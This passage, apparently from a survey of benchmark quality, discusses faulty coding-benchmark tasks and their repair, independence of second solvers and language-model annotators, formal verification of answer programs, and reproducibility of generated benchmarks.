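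The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, which exceeds Epoch AI's estimate even if the 362 tasks outside that selection have no faults. A maintainer's approval is good evidence that the reference patch works, but much weaker evidence that the accompanying tests will give the right result for a different solution, because the developers wrote them to check their own patch.

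### Whether the faults were repaired

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified instead of repairing it. It had also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference patches from memory, a problem that better tests would not solve. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes the company for publishing its findings without saying which tasks were faulty. Yu and colleagues released their stronger tests for all 500 tasks, but adding tests only makes a grader stricter, so correct solutions that fail the original tests would still fail.

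OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but it had similar problems. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Engineers found faults in 249 tasks, while AI agents under human supervision found faults in 200. The two reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

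This time, other researchers repaired the benchmark. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, which took twenty-three engineers 404 hours. When the tests required something the instructions omitted, the engineers usually added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, then solved the task from the new text alone. The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the tests.

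One of these tasks asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to use the folder's name when an application's name was unreadable, so models reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". None of the systems tested on the original version solved the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

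The engineers had less success with weak tests. They discarded 33 of the 34 tasks in that category instead of writing new tests, and added one check to the remaining task. In one discarded task, a program had to store and retrieve data, but the tests covered only error handling. A version that stored nothing and always reported failure would have passed.

On the repaired set, the reference patch passes all 642 tasks and an empty patch fails them all. The best system solves 99.4% of the tasks, and each task is solved by at least one leading model. These model results are strong evidence, independent of the reference patches, that the tasks are solvable. But weak tests would also produce high scores, so the results are not evidence that the remaining tests reject every wrong patch.

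Grading the same patches before and after a repair shows more directly what changed. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, gives two examples in which the instructions stayed the same. In one, the original tests required a description to be stored in a particular form, and three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 that failed them passed the repaired tests. In the other, the original tests covered only some of the error types named in the instructions, so an incomplete patch passed them but failed the repaired tests.

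Developers also revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench for the τ³-bench release, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026). They edited the customer's instructions or the expected actions but did not change the airline's written policies. Two of the revised tasks depend on the same ambiguous clause, and the answer key for one permits a workaround that the agent must refuse in the other. Each task now has its own instructions that resolve the ambiguity, but any new task that relies on the clause will have the same problem.

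## Second solvers and panels of language models

A second program that solves the same items may reveal that the reference program follows the wrong rule, because a wrong answer from one program will often differ from the other's answer. Mutation analysis can't reveal this kind of error. Comparing two programs is the closest substitute for inter-annotator agreement. As with human annotators, agreement between the programs is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently.

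### The arithmetic of two solvers

Suppose two solvers are each wrong on 5% of items, and every item has ten equally likely wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items. They give the same wrong answer on a tenth of those, or 0.025% of all items. In a benchmark of 10,000 items, the solvers would disagree on about 970. If the developers settled those disagreements correctly, two or three errors would remain.

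Now suppose that 1% of items lead both solvers to the same wrong answer, perhaps because both programmers misread the same rule, while each solver is still wrong on 5% of items overall. About 100 of the 10,000 answers are now wrong without causing a disagreement, 40 times as many as before. Even so, the agreement rate rises from 90.3% to 92.2%, because some mistakes that used to cause disagreements now coincide.

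Two solvers that are both wrong are also more likely to agree when there are few possible answers. In the network benchmark, every answer is "yes" or "no", so they always agree. Even if their mistakes were independent, 0.25% of items would have undetected errors, ten times as many as with ten possible wrong answers. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing more than the final answer. For example, if both solvers list everyone who can receive a message from A, two faulty lists are less likely to match by accident.

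Shared code can cause two solvers to make the same mistake. Suppose the generator saves each graph as a list of links, and the answer program reads the list with a function called a parser. The parser mistakenly records every link in both directions. A colleague writes a second solver that uses a different search method but the same parser. In the earlier graph, both solvers find a route from E to A, although there is none. They will agree on every wrong answer that the parser causes, even if both search methods are correct. A solver with its own code for extracting links from the English sentences would correctly answer "no". It could also reveal sentences that misstate the graph.

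### Whether separately written programs fail independently

By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in aircraft controls and railway signalling. Some argued that such pairs also made testing cheaper, since testers could run both programs on many inputs and accept the result whenever the two outputs matched. The argument for a second solver is the same. It depends on the programs failing independently, but programs can make the same mistakes even when they share no code.

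Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working from the same specification and without discussing it with one another, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

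The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if the points are on a line. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

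Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation for these faults, that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They don't blame the specification, because they had already used an earlier experiment to remove its ambiguities. The programs came from two universities, but the common faults they first analysed all affected programs from both. The experiment covered only one fairly small problem, and they warn that the result may not hold for others.

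Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million new inputs, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

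The failures were concentrated in two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them all. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

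Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in every group of three and took a majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst groups failed on 419. Voting therefore removed most of the failures that only one program had, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

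In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. They compared how often two programs failed the same tests with how often this would happen by chance. For example, if one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, they would share 10 × 20 / 100 = 2 failures by chance, on average. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but still far more than expected by chance.

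When five programs voted, the probability of a fully correct result rose from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Developers who want an AI-written second solver would therefore do better to use a different model, since asking the same one to write in another programming language will probably add little.

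### Second solvers in recent benchmarks

*BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that turns existing programming problems into harder ones. A language model first modifies the reference solution, then writes a new problem statement and tests to match it. The system checks the result by comparing three sets of answers to the problem's public examples:

- the outputs of the reference solution;
- the outputs of a brute-force solver, which a language model writes from the problem statement alone;
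- the answers of a language model that reads the statement and works out the outputs without running any code.

A brute-force solver tries every possibility. For the network benchmark, it could list every route a message might take from A to B through other people and check whether any route uses only links that exist. The solver is slow but simple, so its author is less likely to make a subtle mistake.

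The comparison can also locate a fault, because the three sources have different information. If the brute-force solver and the reader agree but the reference solution differs, then probably either the reference is wrong or the statement describes a different task. If only the brute-force solver differs, it probably has a bug. The system repairs the part that seems faulty and rejects the problem if three repairs don't resolve the conflict.

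It then runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests, except those too large for it to finish. This exception can leave much of a benchmark unchecked, and the check would miss any fault that appears only in large graphs. The number of possible paths from A to B grows from 16 in a network of five people to about 17 quadrillion in a network of 20.

Some faulty problems still passed the comparison. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, later reviewed the accepted contest problems and classified 89.9% to 97.7% of them as valid, depending on which model had created them. If these classifications were right, about 2% to 10% of the accepted problems were faulty. These figures are only rough estimates because the reviewer was itself a language model.

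Scientific programming problems often have no brute-force solution, so the system in *BenchEvolver* asks a model to solve each problem from the statement alone, up to three times. It accepts the problem if the best attempt passes at least half of the tests. This checks for details missing from the statement, but *BenchEvolver* acknowledges that it doesn't certify scientific correctness, since two solutions from the same model may share numerical blind spots.

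Developers can also measure how separate their solvers are. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIP-V, a benchmark of 100,000 generated video clips with a million questions, such as which gear in a set turns most slowly. The clips show 40 kinds of scene, each with its own generator and validator. The validator rebuilds each clip from its seed and recomputes the answers from the drawn scene. During development, these checks exposed rounding errors, objects drawn in the wrong order and colours that were too similar. The validators found no mismatches in the released version.

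To judge how much this agreement was worth, Hanif and colleagues examined what code each validator's answer module imports from the generator:

| Code taken from the generator | Answer modules |
|---|---|
| No simulation or question code | 26 |
| Only helper code for text, clocks or constants | 6 |
| Basic geometry functions | 4 |
| The generator's state or simulation functions | 4 |

They warn that agreement is weaker evidence for the last four modules, because shared code can repeat a mistake. One of these modules handles questions about spinning solids. Its validator shares code with the generator, even though the validator counts the faces by brute force and the generator uses a different method.

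An import audit can't detect shared assumptions. In the clips about flooding, for example, the developers had to choose how water divides among several lower areas. A generator and a validator that both follow this choice will agree, even if a viewer would reasonably expect something else. Checks on the finished video rely less on the generator's data. For 26 kinds of scene, code located the objects in the frames of the first 50 clips, and for 11 of those kinds it also worked out the answers from the frames.

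Hanif and colleagues also tested whether the validators would notice a wrong answer. They deliberately changed three stored answers for each kind of scene, 120 in all, and the validators flagged every one. This shows that the validators compare their results with the stored answers. They could still miss a wrong rule in the generator, because a validator that followed the same rule would calculate the same wrong answer.

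The test also showed that the validators could miss errors in the answers used to score models. The benchmark stores its answers in two files, one with the annotations and one for evaluating models. The validators read only the annotation file, so they reported no errors when the researchers corrupted only the evaluation file. The researchers therefore compared the two files directly and found that they matched for all million questions. Without this comparison, the validators could have approved one set of answers while models were scored against another.

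### Proving the answer program correct

Formal verification can remove the need for a second solver. Developers write a specification, which states in a formal language what a correct output must satisfy. They write a proof that the program meets the specification, and software checks each step. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while comparing two solvers on sample inputs covers only those samples.

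For the network benchmark, the specification could be that the output is "yes" exactly when some sequence of people runs from A to B and each person has a link to the next. The program with the faulty parser would violate this specification, so no valid proof could exist for it. But if the specification's author wrote "a link to or from the next", the same program would satisfy it. A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, so people still have to decide whether the specification requires the right thing.

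That judgement is difficult even for experts. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a specification, a program and a checked proof. Experts reviewed every specification. The researchers then tested the specifications with deliberately wrong outputs, many of them produced by mutants of the correct programs, and 60 specifications accepted at least one wrong output.

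One of these problems asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. The program never produced such an output, so its proof was valid despite the gap. Xie and colleagues could run this test automatically on 85% of the specifications and reviewed the rest manually.

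A specification can also be too strict. Xie and colleagues argue that theirs are not, because each one has a proof for a program that a contest website accepted. This argument is convincing when every input has only one correct output. When an input has several, the proof shows only that one correct program satisfies the specification. For example, a problem might accept any shortest route while its specification demands the alphabetically first one. A program that always chooses that route would have a valid proof, but other correct programs would violate the specification.

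Developers can detect loose specifications by requiring proof both that the program's output meets the specification and that the specification allows no other output. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. It gives the example of a program that returns the larger of two numbers, with a specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as the first number. For 3 and 5, the program correctly returns 5. The first proof succeeds because 5 is at least 3, but the second fails because the specification would also allow 3, 4 or 100.

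Even proofs in both directions can't show that the program and its specification match the original question. If both describe the smaller of two numbers when the question asks for the larger, they are equivalent but wrong. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step in which a model translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm. In their experiments, a language model did this check instead of a user.

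Zeng and colleagues also give evidence that such errors are common. An earlier analysis had found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in the DafnySynthesis benchmark were wrong, and they found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

A proof about the answer program doesn't cover the rendering either, so it can't reveal a misleading sentence template. Formal methods also suit some programs better than others. Xie and colleagues had to exclude problems involving decimal arithmetic or certain data structures, and they discarded any others they couldn't verify within the time limit.

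### When language models make the same mistakes

A program can determine whether a reply is polite or a summary is faithful only if someone first reduces the question to explicit rules. For such items, developers may ask several language models for labels and treat their agreement like agreement between people. Here too, agreement is good evidence that the labels are correct only if the models' mistakes are largely independent.

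Models' answers to multiple-choice tests are far from independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, meaning that on some questions every model chose the same wrong answer.

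*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined two public leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models, and found that models from the same family tended to choose the same wrong answers. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, also chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a panel of the best available models may be less independent than a panel of weaker ones.

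Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will agree with each other and both be marked wrong. Models that agree on an answer different from the key are therefore a good reason to recheck the question, but their agreement alone can't establish whether the models or the key are wrong.

Correlation also limits how much developers gain from a larger panel. Suppose *n* models give numerical ratings, their errors have equal variance, and the correlation between the errors of any two models is ρ. The average of their ratings is then as precise as the average from this many independent models:

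n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.4, the result is 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1. Adding more models at the same correlation can't raise it above 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

### Testing a model against human annotators

Developers can find out whether a model is a suitable annotator by comparing its labels with people's, but the answer depends heavily on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human judgements. For GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.84 on a dataset about following instructions to −0.24 on one about conversation safety. On the safety dataset, individual people also agreed only weakly with the combined human judgement (kappa 0.27).

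The models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, and they agreed with human annotators more closely on text written by people than on text written by machines. Both patterns are a concern for benchmarks, which often need expert labels or judgements of model output. Today's models are much stronger, but developers should still follow Bavaresco and colleagues' recommendation to check a model against human labels for the particular task before relying on it.

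*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether replacing human annotators with a model is justified. The procedure requires only a modest number of human-labeled items. In experiments with ten datasets and six models, the models could sometimes replace human annotators, depending partly on the wording of the prompt.

Another way to make the decision is to see what happens to agreement when a model takes a person's place. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, used these steps:

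1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human annotators.
2. Replace one person's labels with the model's, and calculate alpha again.
3. Repeat this for each person in turn.
4. Recalculate all the values on many random samples of the items, to see how much they vary.
5. Test whether the average change is small enough to ignore.

The final step is an equivalence test. In the usual significance test, a low p-value is evidence of a difference, but here it is evidence that the change lies within a margin the researchers chose in advance. The model passed on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on a set of political claims (p = 0.155). The data on political claims were too weak to show that the model is equivalent to people, which doesn't prove that it differs from them.

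Both tests were designed for groups of people who label the same items, but large projects often give different items to different people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method for such projects. It repeatedly draws random items, selects a few human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's label. The model passes if agreement in the mixed groups is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human groups. About 100 items were often enough. Models passed in about half of the real-world experiments, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

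Passing shows that a model is about as good a member of the group as another person would be, but its labels may still be wrong. If all the annotators misread a guideline, a model that makes the same mistake will pass, and one that applies the guideline correctly may fail. The test of He and colleagues checks for equivalence, so it could also fail a model for raising agreement too much. AltRA-Test would not, because it penalizes only a drop in agreement.

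All of these tests require some human labels, so developers who want to replace every annotator with a model must still recruit people to label a sample. That sample must come from the task the model will annotate.

### Asking the same model again

Running one model several times is easier than assembling a panel, but every run comes from the same training and has the same systematic biases. The runs therefore resemble one annotator labeling the items several times rather than several annotators, even though the answers can vary from run to run.

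Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, tested this approach on all 4.2 million examples in a collection of training data. They had a language model, LongCat-2.0, label each example five times for whether the response attempted what the user asked. Each pass marked about 3% of the examples as noncompliant, but only 1.28% received that label in all five passes. More than half of the noncompliant labels from any single pass were therefore not repeated in all the others.

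The researchers also labelled 450 examples by hand, 300 of which had received the same label in all five passes. They then compared the human labels with the model's:

| Labels from the model | Examples | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 450 | 83.3% |
| Majority of five passes | 450 | 82.4% |
| Unanimous in five passes | 300 | 92.0% |

Agreement rose from 83.3% with one pass to 92.0% with five only because the researchers discarded the 150 examples on which the passes differed. On the remaining 300, the first pass had already given the same labels. When the researchers kept all 450 examples and took a majority vote, agreement was slightly lower than with one pass.

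The 450 examples deliberately included many difficult ones. Agreement, adjusted to the proportions of the whole collection, was 95.8% for one pass and 97.2% for unanimous labels. Repeating the labeling was therefore a useful way to find doubtful examples, which made up only 4% of the collection. Discarding such examples could weaken a benchmark, because the items a model labels inconsistently may be the hard cases the benchmark needs.

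Unanimity didn't rule out errors either. Of the 150 hand-labelled examples that all five passes had called noncompliant, people disagreed with the model's label on 20. Glass and Miron point out that repeated passes can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

When they gave the same instructions to a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accepted only 19.5% of the unanimous noncompliant labels in a sample of 2,000. Most of the disputed responses stated that the material supplied didn't contain an answer. LongCat-2.0 counted these as noncompliant, in line with the researchers' definition, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually counted them as compliant.

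The disagreement showed that the two models understood the task differently, which five passes of either model alone would not have shown. Establishing which reading matched the definition required human labels. On the 450 hand-labelled examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with people 50.7% of the time, and a single pass of LongCat-2.0 agreed 83.3% of the time. One of the researchers had written both the model's instructions and the human annotators' guidelines, so the higher figure shows that LongCat-2.0 applied their definition more faithfully, though other people might define noncompliance differently.

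## Rebuilding the benchmark from its released code

Researchers can't rerun the people who labelled a dataset, but anyone can rerun a generator if its developers release the code. The word "reproducibility" then covers three different results:

- The same code and seed produce exactly the same items and answer key.
- The grader gives a model's saved responses the same score as before.
- Models get similar scores on fresh items, generated from new seeds.

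A benchmark can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, if the developers lost the random seed, nobody can rebuild the original items, but models may still score about the same on newly generated ones.

### The same items again

If a rebuilt benchmark matches the published one, the released code almost certainly produced the published items, and nobody edited the answer key by hand afterwards. Readers can compare the two using a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file produces a very different hash.

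Matching hashes also show that the released answer program produced the answer key, so outsiders can look for faults in the key by reading that program's code. But the rebuild repeats every bug, so the hashes match even if the answers are wrong.

### Regrading saved responses

Regrading keeps the original items and model responses and repeats only the final grading step. It shows that the published score follows from those responses, and it can reveal a damaged file or a grader that has changed since publication.

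ArgGYM, the benchmark about overturning conclusions, stores the information its grader needs with each item, so researchers can regrade responses without running the generator. Deveci and colleagues used this information to regrade the reference answers to all 1,440 items, and every one passed. They describe the result as evidence of internal consistency only, because the same argumentation program, PyArg, did the calculations both times.

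Deveci and colleagues therefore repeated the calculations with Arg2P, a separately written program. Its results matched every stored claim status across 11,400 evaluations. The two programs follow different conventions on whether two rules with the same content but different names count as one. Deveci and colleagues searched 17,640 saved model answers for cases where this difference might matter and regraded the 625 they found. Three grades changed, all from fail to pass.

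A language-model grader may give the same response a different score each time. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) measured this for a benchmark in which models build web applications. Three models each built six applications five times, and the grader scored each result once. The researchers then had the grader score each of a fixed set of finished applications five times. Differences between a model's attempts accounted for about 92% of the variance in scores for two of the models and 73.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Regrading was fairly stable, but the grader caused about a quarter of the variance for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

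Outsiders can regrade only what the developers saved. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, comes with records that let anyone recalculate the published totals without going through the companies that ran the models. The records leave out the models' raw text, so outsiders can't reread the responses.

### Scores on fresh items

A benchmark is one draw from everything its generator could produce, and another draw might have been easier. To see how much this matters, researchers can test a model on *k* sets of items from different seeds. If the scores are x₁, x₂, … and their mean is x̄, the usual measure of spread is the standard deviation:

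s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1) )

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model attempted six sets of 200 problems, each selected with a different seed, and solved 51, 48, 50, 40, 53 and 51. As percentages, the scores are 25.5, 24, 25, 20, 26.5 and 25.5, with a mean of 24.4. The squared differences from the mean add up to 26.7, so the sample standard deviation is s = √(26.7 / 5), or 2.3 percentage points. The model always chose its most likely next word, and a second run on one of the sets gave 51 again, so the spread came from the problems.

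Chance alone would produce about this much variation. If a model solves a share *p* of all possible items, its score on *n* independent items has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). With *p* = 0.244 and *n* = 200, that is 3.0 points, slightly more than the observed 2.3. Reducing the standard deviation to one point would take about 1,850 items. If two models of this kind each attempted a different set of 200, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same items makes the comparison fairer, because an easy set then raises both scores.

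Rankings can be more stable than individual scores. *ArtifactArena* (2026) ranks models through matches between artifacts the models built. The researchers took the best artifact from each of 21 models and replayed the tournament on two separate sets of eleven seeds, for 4,620 matches per set. Of the 210 pairs of models, 201 kept their order, seven switched places and two became ties. The top three stayed the same. But the artifacts were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would build equally good ones again.

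*DERELAB* (2026), another benchmark about revising conclusions, tested eight models on 20 draws of its easy items and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.949. This is the share of the variance in scores that comes from consistent differences between models and test conditions rather than from the draw. It rises when those differences are large, so a high value across weak and strong models is poor evidence that two closely matched models would keep their order from one draw to another.

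Close comparisons between agents can depend on which test levels are drawn. Unless the user supplies a seed, ProcGen, a set of video games with generated levels, tests the same trained agent on different levels each time. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) compared agents with different encoders, the part of the network that processes the game screen. In one game, the p-value for the difference in their scores on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three draws, so a researcher who made only one draw could have reported a significant difference or none. The paper now fixes every seed, averages each result over three draws, and never counts repeated tests of the same agent as independent evidence.

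Fresh seeds leave the generator itself untested, because a faulty template or rule affects every draw in the same way.

### What a release must contain

Two recent releases show what outsiders need to rebuild a benchmark. *ExBind* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can pick out the exact part of a web page, drawing or table that an instruction refers to, such as the status cell for the project owned by Team B.

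ArgGYM is the other example. Between them, the two releases contain the following:

- The finished items and answer key, with a hash for each file. ExBind has 250 items in its broad set and 240 in a targeted set. ArgGYM's 1,440 items are frozen, and its developers keep them apart from anything the generator produces later.
- The seed for each set, and the number of items of each kind. ExBind's broad set uses seed 20260823 with 50 items for each of five families, and its targeted set uses seed 20260824 with 40 items for each combination of family and level.
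- A record of which seeds the developers accepted, as in ArgGYM.
- Exact versions of the code and of the programs it depends on. ExBind names a version of each generator, and ArgGYM specifies PyArg 2.0.2.
- The commands for every stage. ExBind's run from generating the items, through collecting and scoring the models' answers, to building the tables in the paper.
- The models' answers and the settings that produced them.

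Wang and colleagues tested their generation commands on a small run that produced five broad items and six targeted ones. This shows that the commands work, but only a full run could show that the complete files match their hashes. The release also lists which details of earlier model runs the researchers could no longer recover, so readers can see where exact repetition is impossible.

### How a rebuild goes wrong

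Suppose the network benchmark's developers publish their code and the seed 7, but not the version of the library that supplies the random numbers. The old version uses one random number per link to decide whether the link exists. An update uses two for the first link, which shifts the numbers used for all later links. The code still runs without an error and produces sensible questions with correct answers, but the graphs differ from those in the original benchmark.

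Combining old and new files can produce misleading scores. If half of the answers are "yes" in both versions, a model that answered every original item correctly would score about 50% against the rebuilt key. Two laboratories could also report scores for "seed 7" without realizing that their models had answered different questions. Comparing the files' hashes would reveal the change.

Library developers make such changes deliberately. NumPy's *Compatibility policy* allows new feature releases of the widely used Python library to change the sequence of random numbers to make the code faster or add functions. It guarantees the same sequence only for the same seed and the same series of calls, on the same build of NumPy, in the same environment and on the same machine. Even asking for five numbers at once may give different results from asking for one number five times.

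Under a policy dating from 2008, NumPy used to promise that a seed would give the same results in every version, apart from changes due to rounding or corrections. Kern (2018), in *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy*, proposed dropping this promise because it had blocked faster and more accurate methods and driven away volunteers who had written them. The promise could also never be fully kept, since the same version could give different numbers on different computers. Kern advises anyone who needs to reproduce results exactly to keep every piece of software at the same version, possibly including the operating system. NumPy still offers its old generator, which its developers no longer change even to correct errors, but its results can also differ between machines.

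Collections without a fixed order cause a similar problem. Python may list the names in a set in a different order each time a program starts, so a generator that picks names by position can select a different person from the same random number. Sorting the names first prevents this.

The order of the options can change a model's results even when the options themselves are identical. Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 120 table items that each came with a list of possible cells. It got 63 right with the list in its original order, and 77, 71 and 68 with the same cells in three other orders. Its result on 76 of the items changed with the order. A rebuild that shuffles the options is therefore a different test for such a model.

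Rounding can also change an item. Computers store most decimals approximately, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A generator that keeps only routes whose total is at most 0.6 would reject this route with the first order of addition and keep it with the second. Every later random choice may then differ. According to NumPy, one of its functions may return completely different but equally valid numbers on a different build.

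Keeping the software on one computer unchanged doesn't help if the generator relies on a service that someone else runs. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) repeated published experiments that used commercial language models. One study had reported that 85.5% of translations from the programming language Go succeeded. Repeating it on part of the original data gave a 95% interval of 50.1% to 54.5%. A company may have changed its model, or the original paper may have omitted an important detail. In either case, a benchmark that calls such a service to generate items could come out very differently the next time.

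### When a language model wrote the items

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 16,669 exam questions with answers. The models ran at a temperature of 0.8, which makes their wording vary, so the same prompts would produce different questions on a second run. A seed in the researchers' own code cannot prevent this, and the companies that provide the models may later withdraw them.

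The release therefore has to contain the outputs. Zheng and colleagues published the questions, the prompt templates, and what they call validation traces. These traces contain the models' responses to each question, the answers extracted from them, the scoring method, and any warning that a question was faulty. Outsiders can't regenerate the original questions, but they can use these records to check how the researchers reduced the 16,669 questions to 14,893. The records don't show whether another run would produce questions of the same quality.

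Developers can confine the problem to the step that uses language models. In A2RBench, language models wrote the rules as code, and ordinary programs then computed the answers. Anyone with the saved code and inputs can repeat that calculation exactly.

### How often released code runs

Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks of language-model safety released between late 2022 and late 2024. Two doctoral researchers worked separately, spent up to four hours on each benchmark, and counted the better of their results. They got example scripts to run for 68% of the benchmarks, but only 39% ran without changes to the code. The most common obstacles were mismatched library versions and references to folders that did not exist on other computers. The researchers found no significant improvement over the period.

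Even the 39% is a generous figure here, because a script that runs may still produce different items or scores. Code can also stop working when a library changes, as could happen to code written before version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library. Chu and colleagues point out that users who each fix such code in their own way may run slightly different tests under the same name.

For its 2026 track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires authors to submit their code if their main contribution is something like a benchmark suite or a data generator. The code must be documented and executable, and the organizers may reject a paper without review if it isn't. Authors who submit datasets must also describe them in Croissant, a machine-readable format. According to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*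 (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), this description must now cover topics such as the data's limitations, biases and intended uses.

Authors explain how they made the data in one field of the description. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, they should report inter-annotator agreement there, where available, and for synthetic data they should document the seeds or prompts, or the generator. When no annotators took part, authors can therefore provide a record of how a program made the data, and they don't have to show that the code rebuilds the published items.

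### Training on a public generator

A public generator gives model developers unlimited practice problems, so critics can object that a high score may reflect training on the benchmark's templates. Defenders reply that a model can't have memorized the answers to items that didn't exist during its training.

Memorized answers are a problem for fixed benchmarks. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied small models whose training data included problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and found that this created an "illusion of competence". The inflated performance was brittle and depended on the length of the solutions and how much randomness the models used to write them. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the strongest benchmarks in its field avoid the problem by regenerating every item.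 They reduce a real web page to a description of its structure, then write a fictional page with that structure.

This works only if the generator can produce enough different items. A network of three people has six possible one-way links, so there are only 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs. A benchmark of 10,000 such items would repeat each graph about 156 times on average if all were equally likely, and a new seed would produce the same graphs again. With 20 people there are 380 possible links and more than 10¹¹⁴ graphs, so repetition is not a concern.

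Even then, training on problems from the same generator can raise scores on items the model has never seen. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on problems from ArgGYM's generator, using different seeds from those of the test items. Its success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3% on fresh items and from 20.8% to 52.7% on the frozen benchmark. Comparing scores on the two sets would therefore not have revealed the training.

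Familiarity with particular settings does not explain all of the improvement, because the model also rose from 6.2% to 38.4% on levels structurally harder than any it had practised. But little of the improvement carried over to other tests. Scores on 13 outside benchmarks changed by −0.8 to +5.4 percentage points, and the largest gains came partly from the model finishing its answers within the length limit more often. This was a single training run of one model, but it confirms the objection that a large gain on fresh items need not mean a similar gain in reasoning elsewhere.

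NeurIPS (2026) permits keeping some items private if the main contribution is public, but this would not solve the problem. For a model that has trained on the generator's output, private items from the same generator are no harder than any other new items from it. Items from a different generator, or from other benchmarks of the same ability, are a better test.

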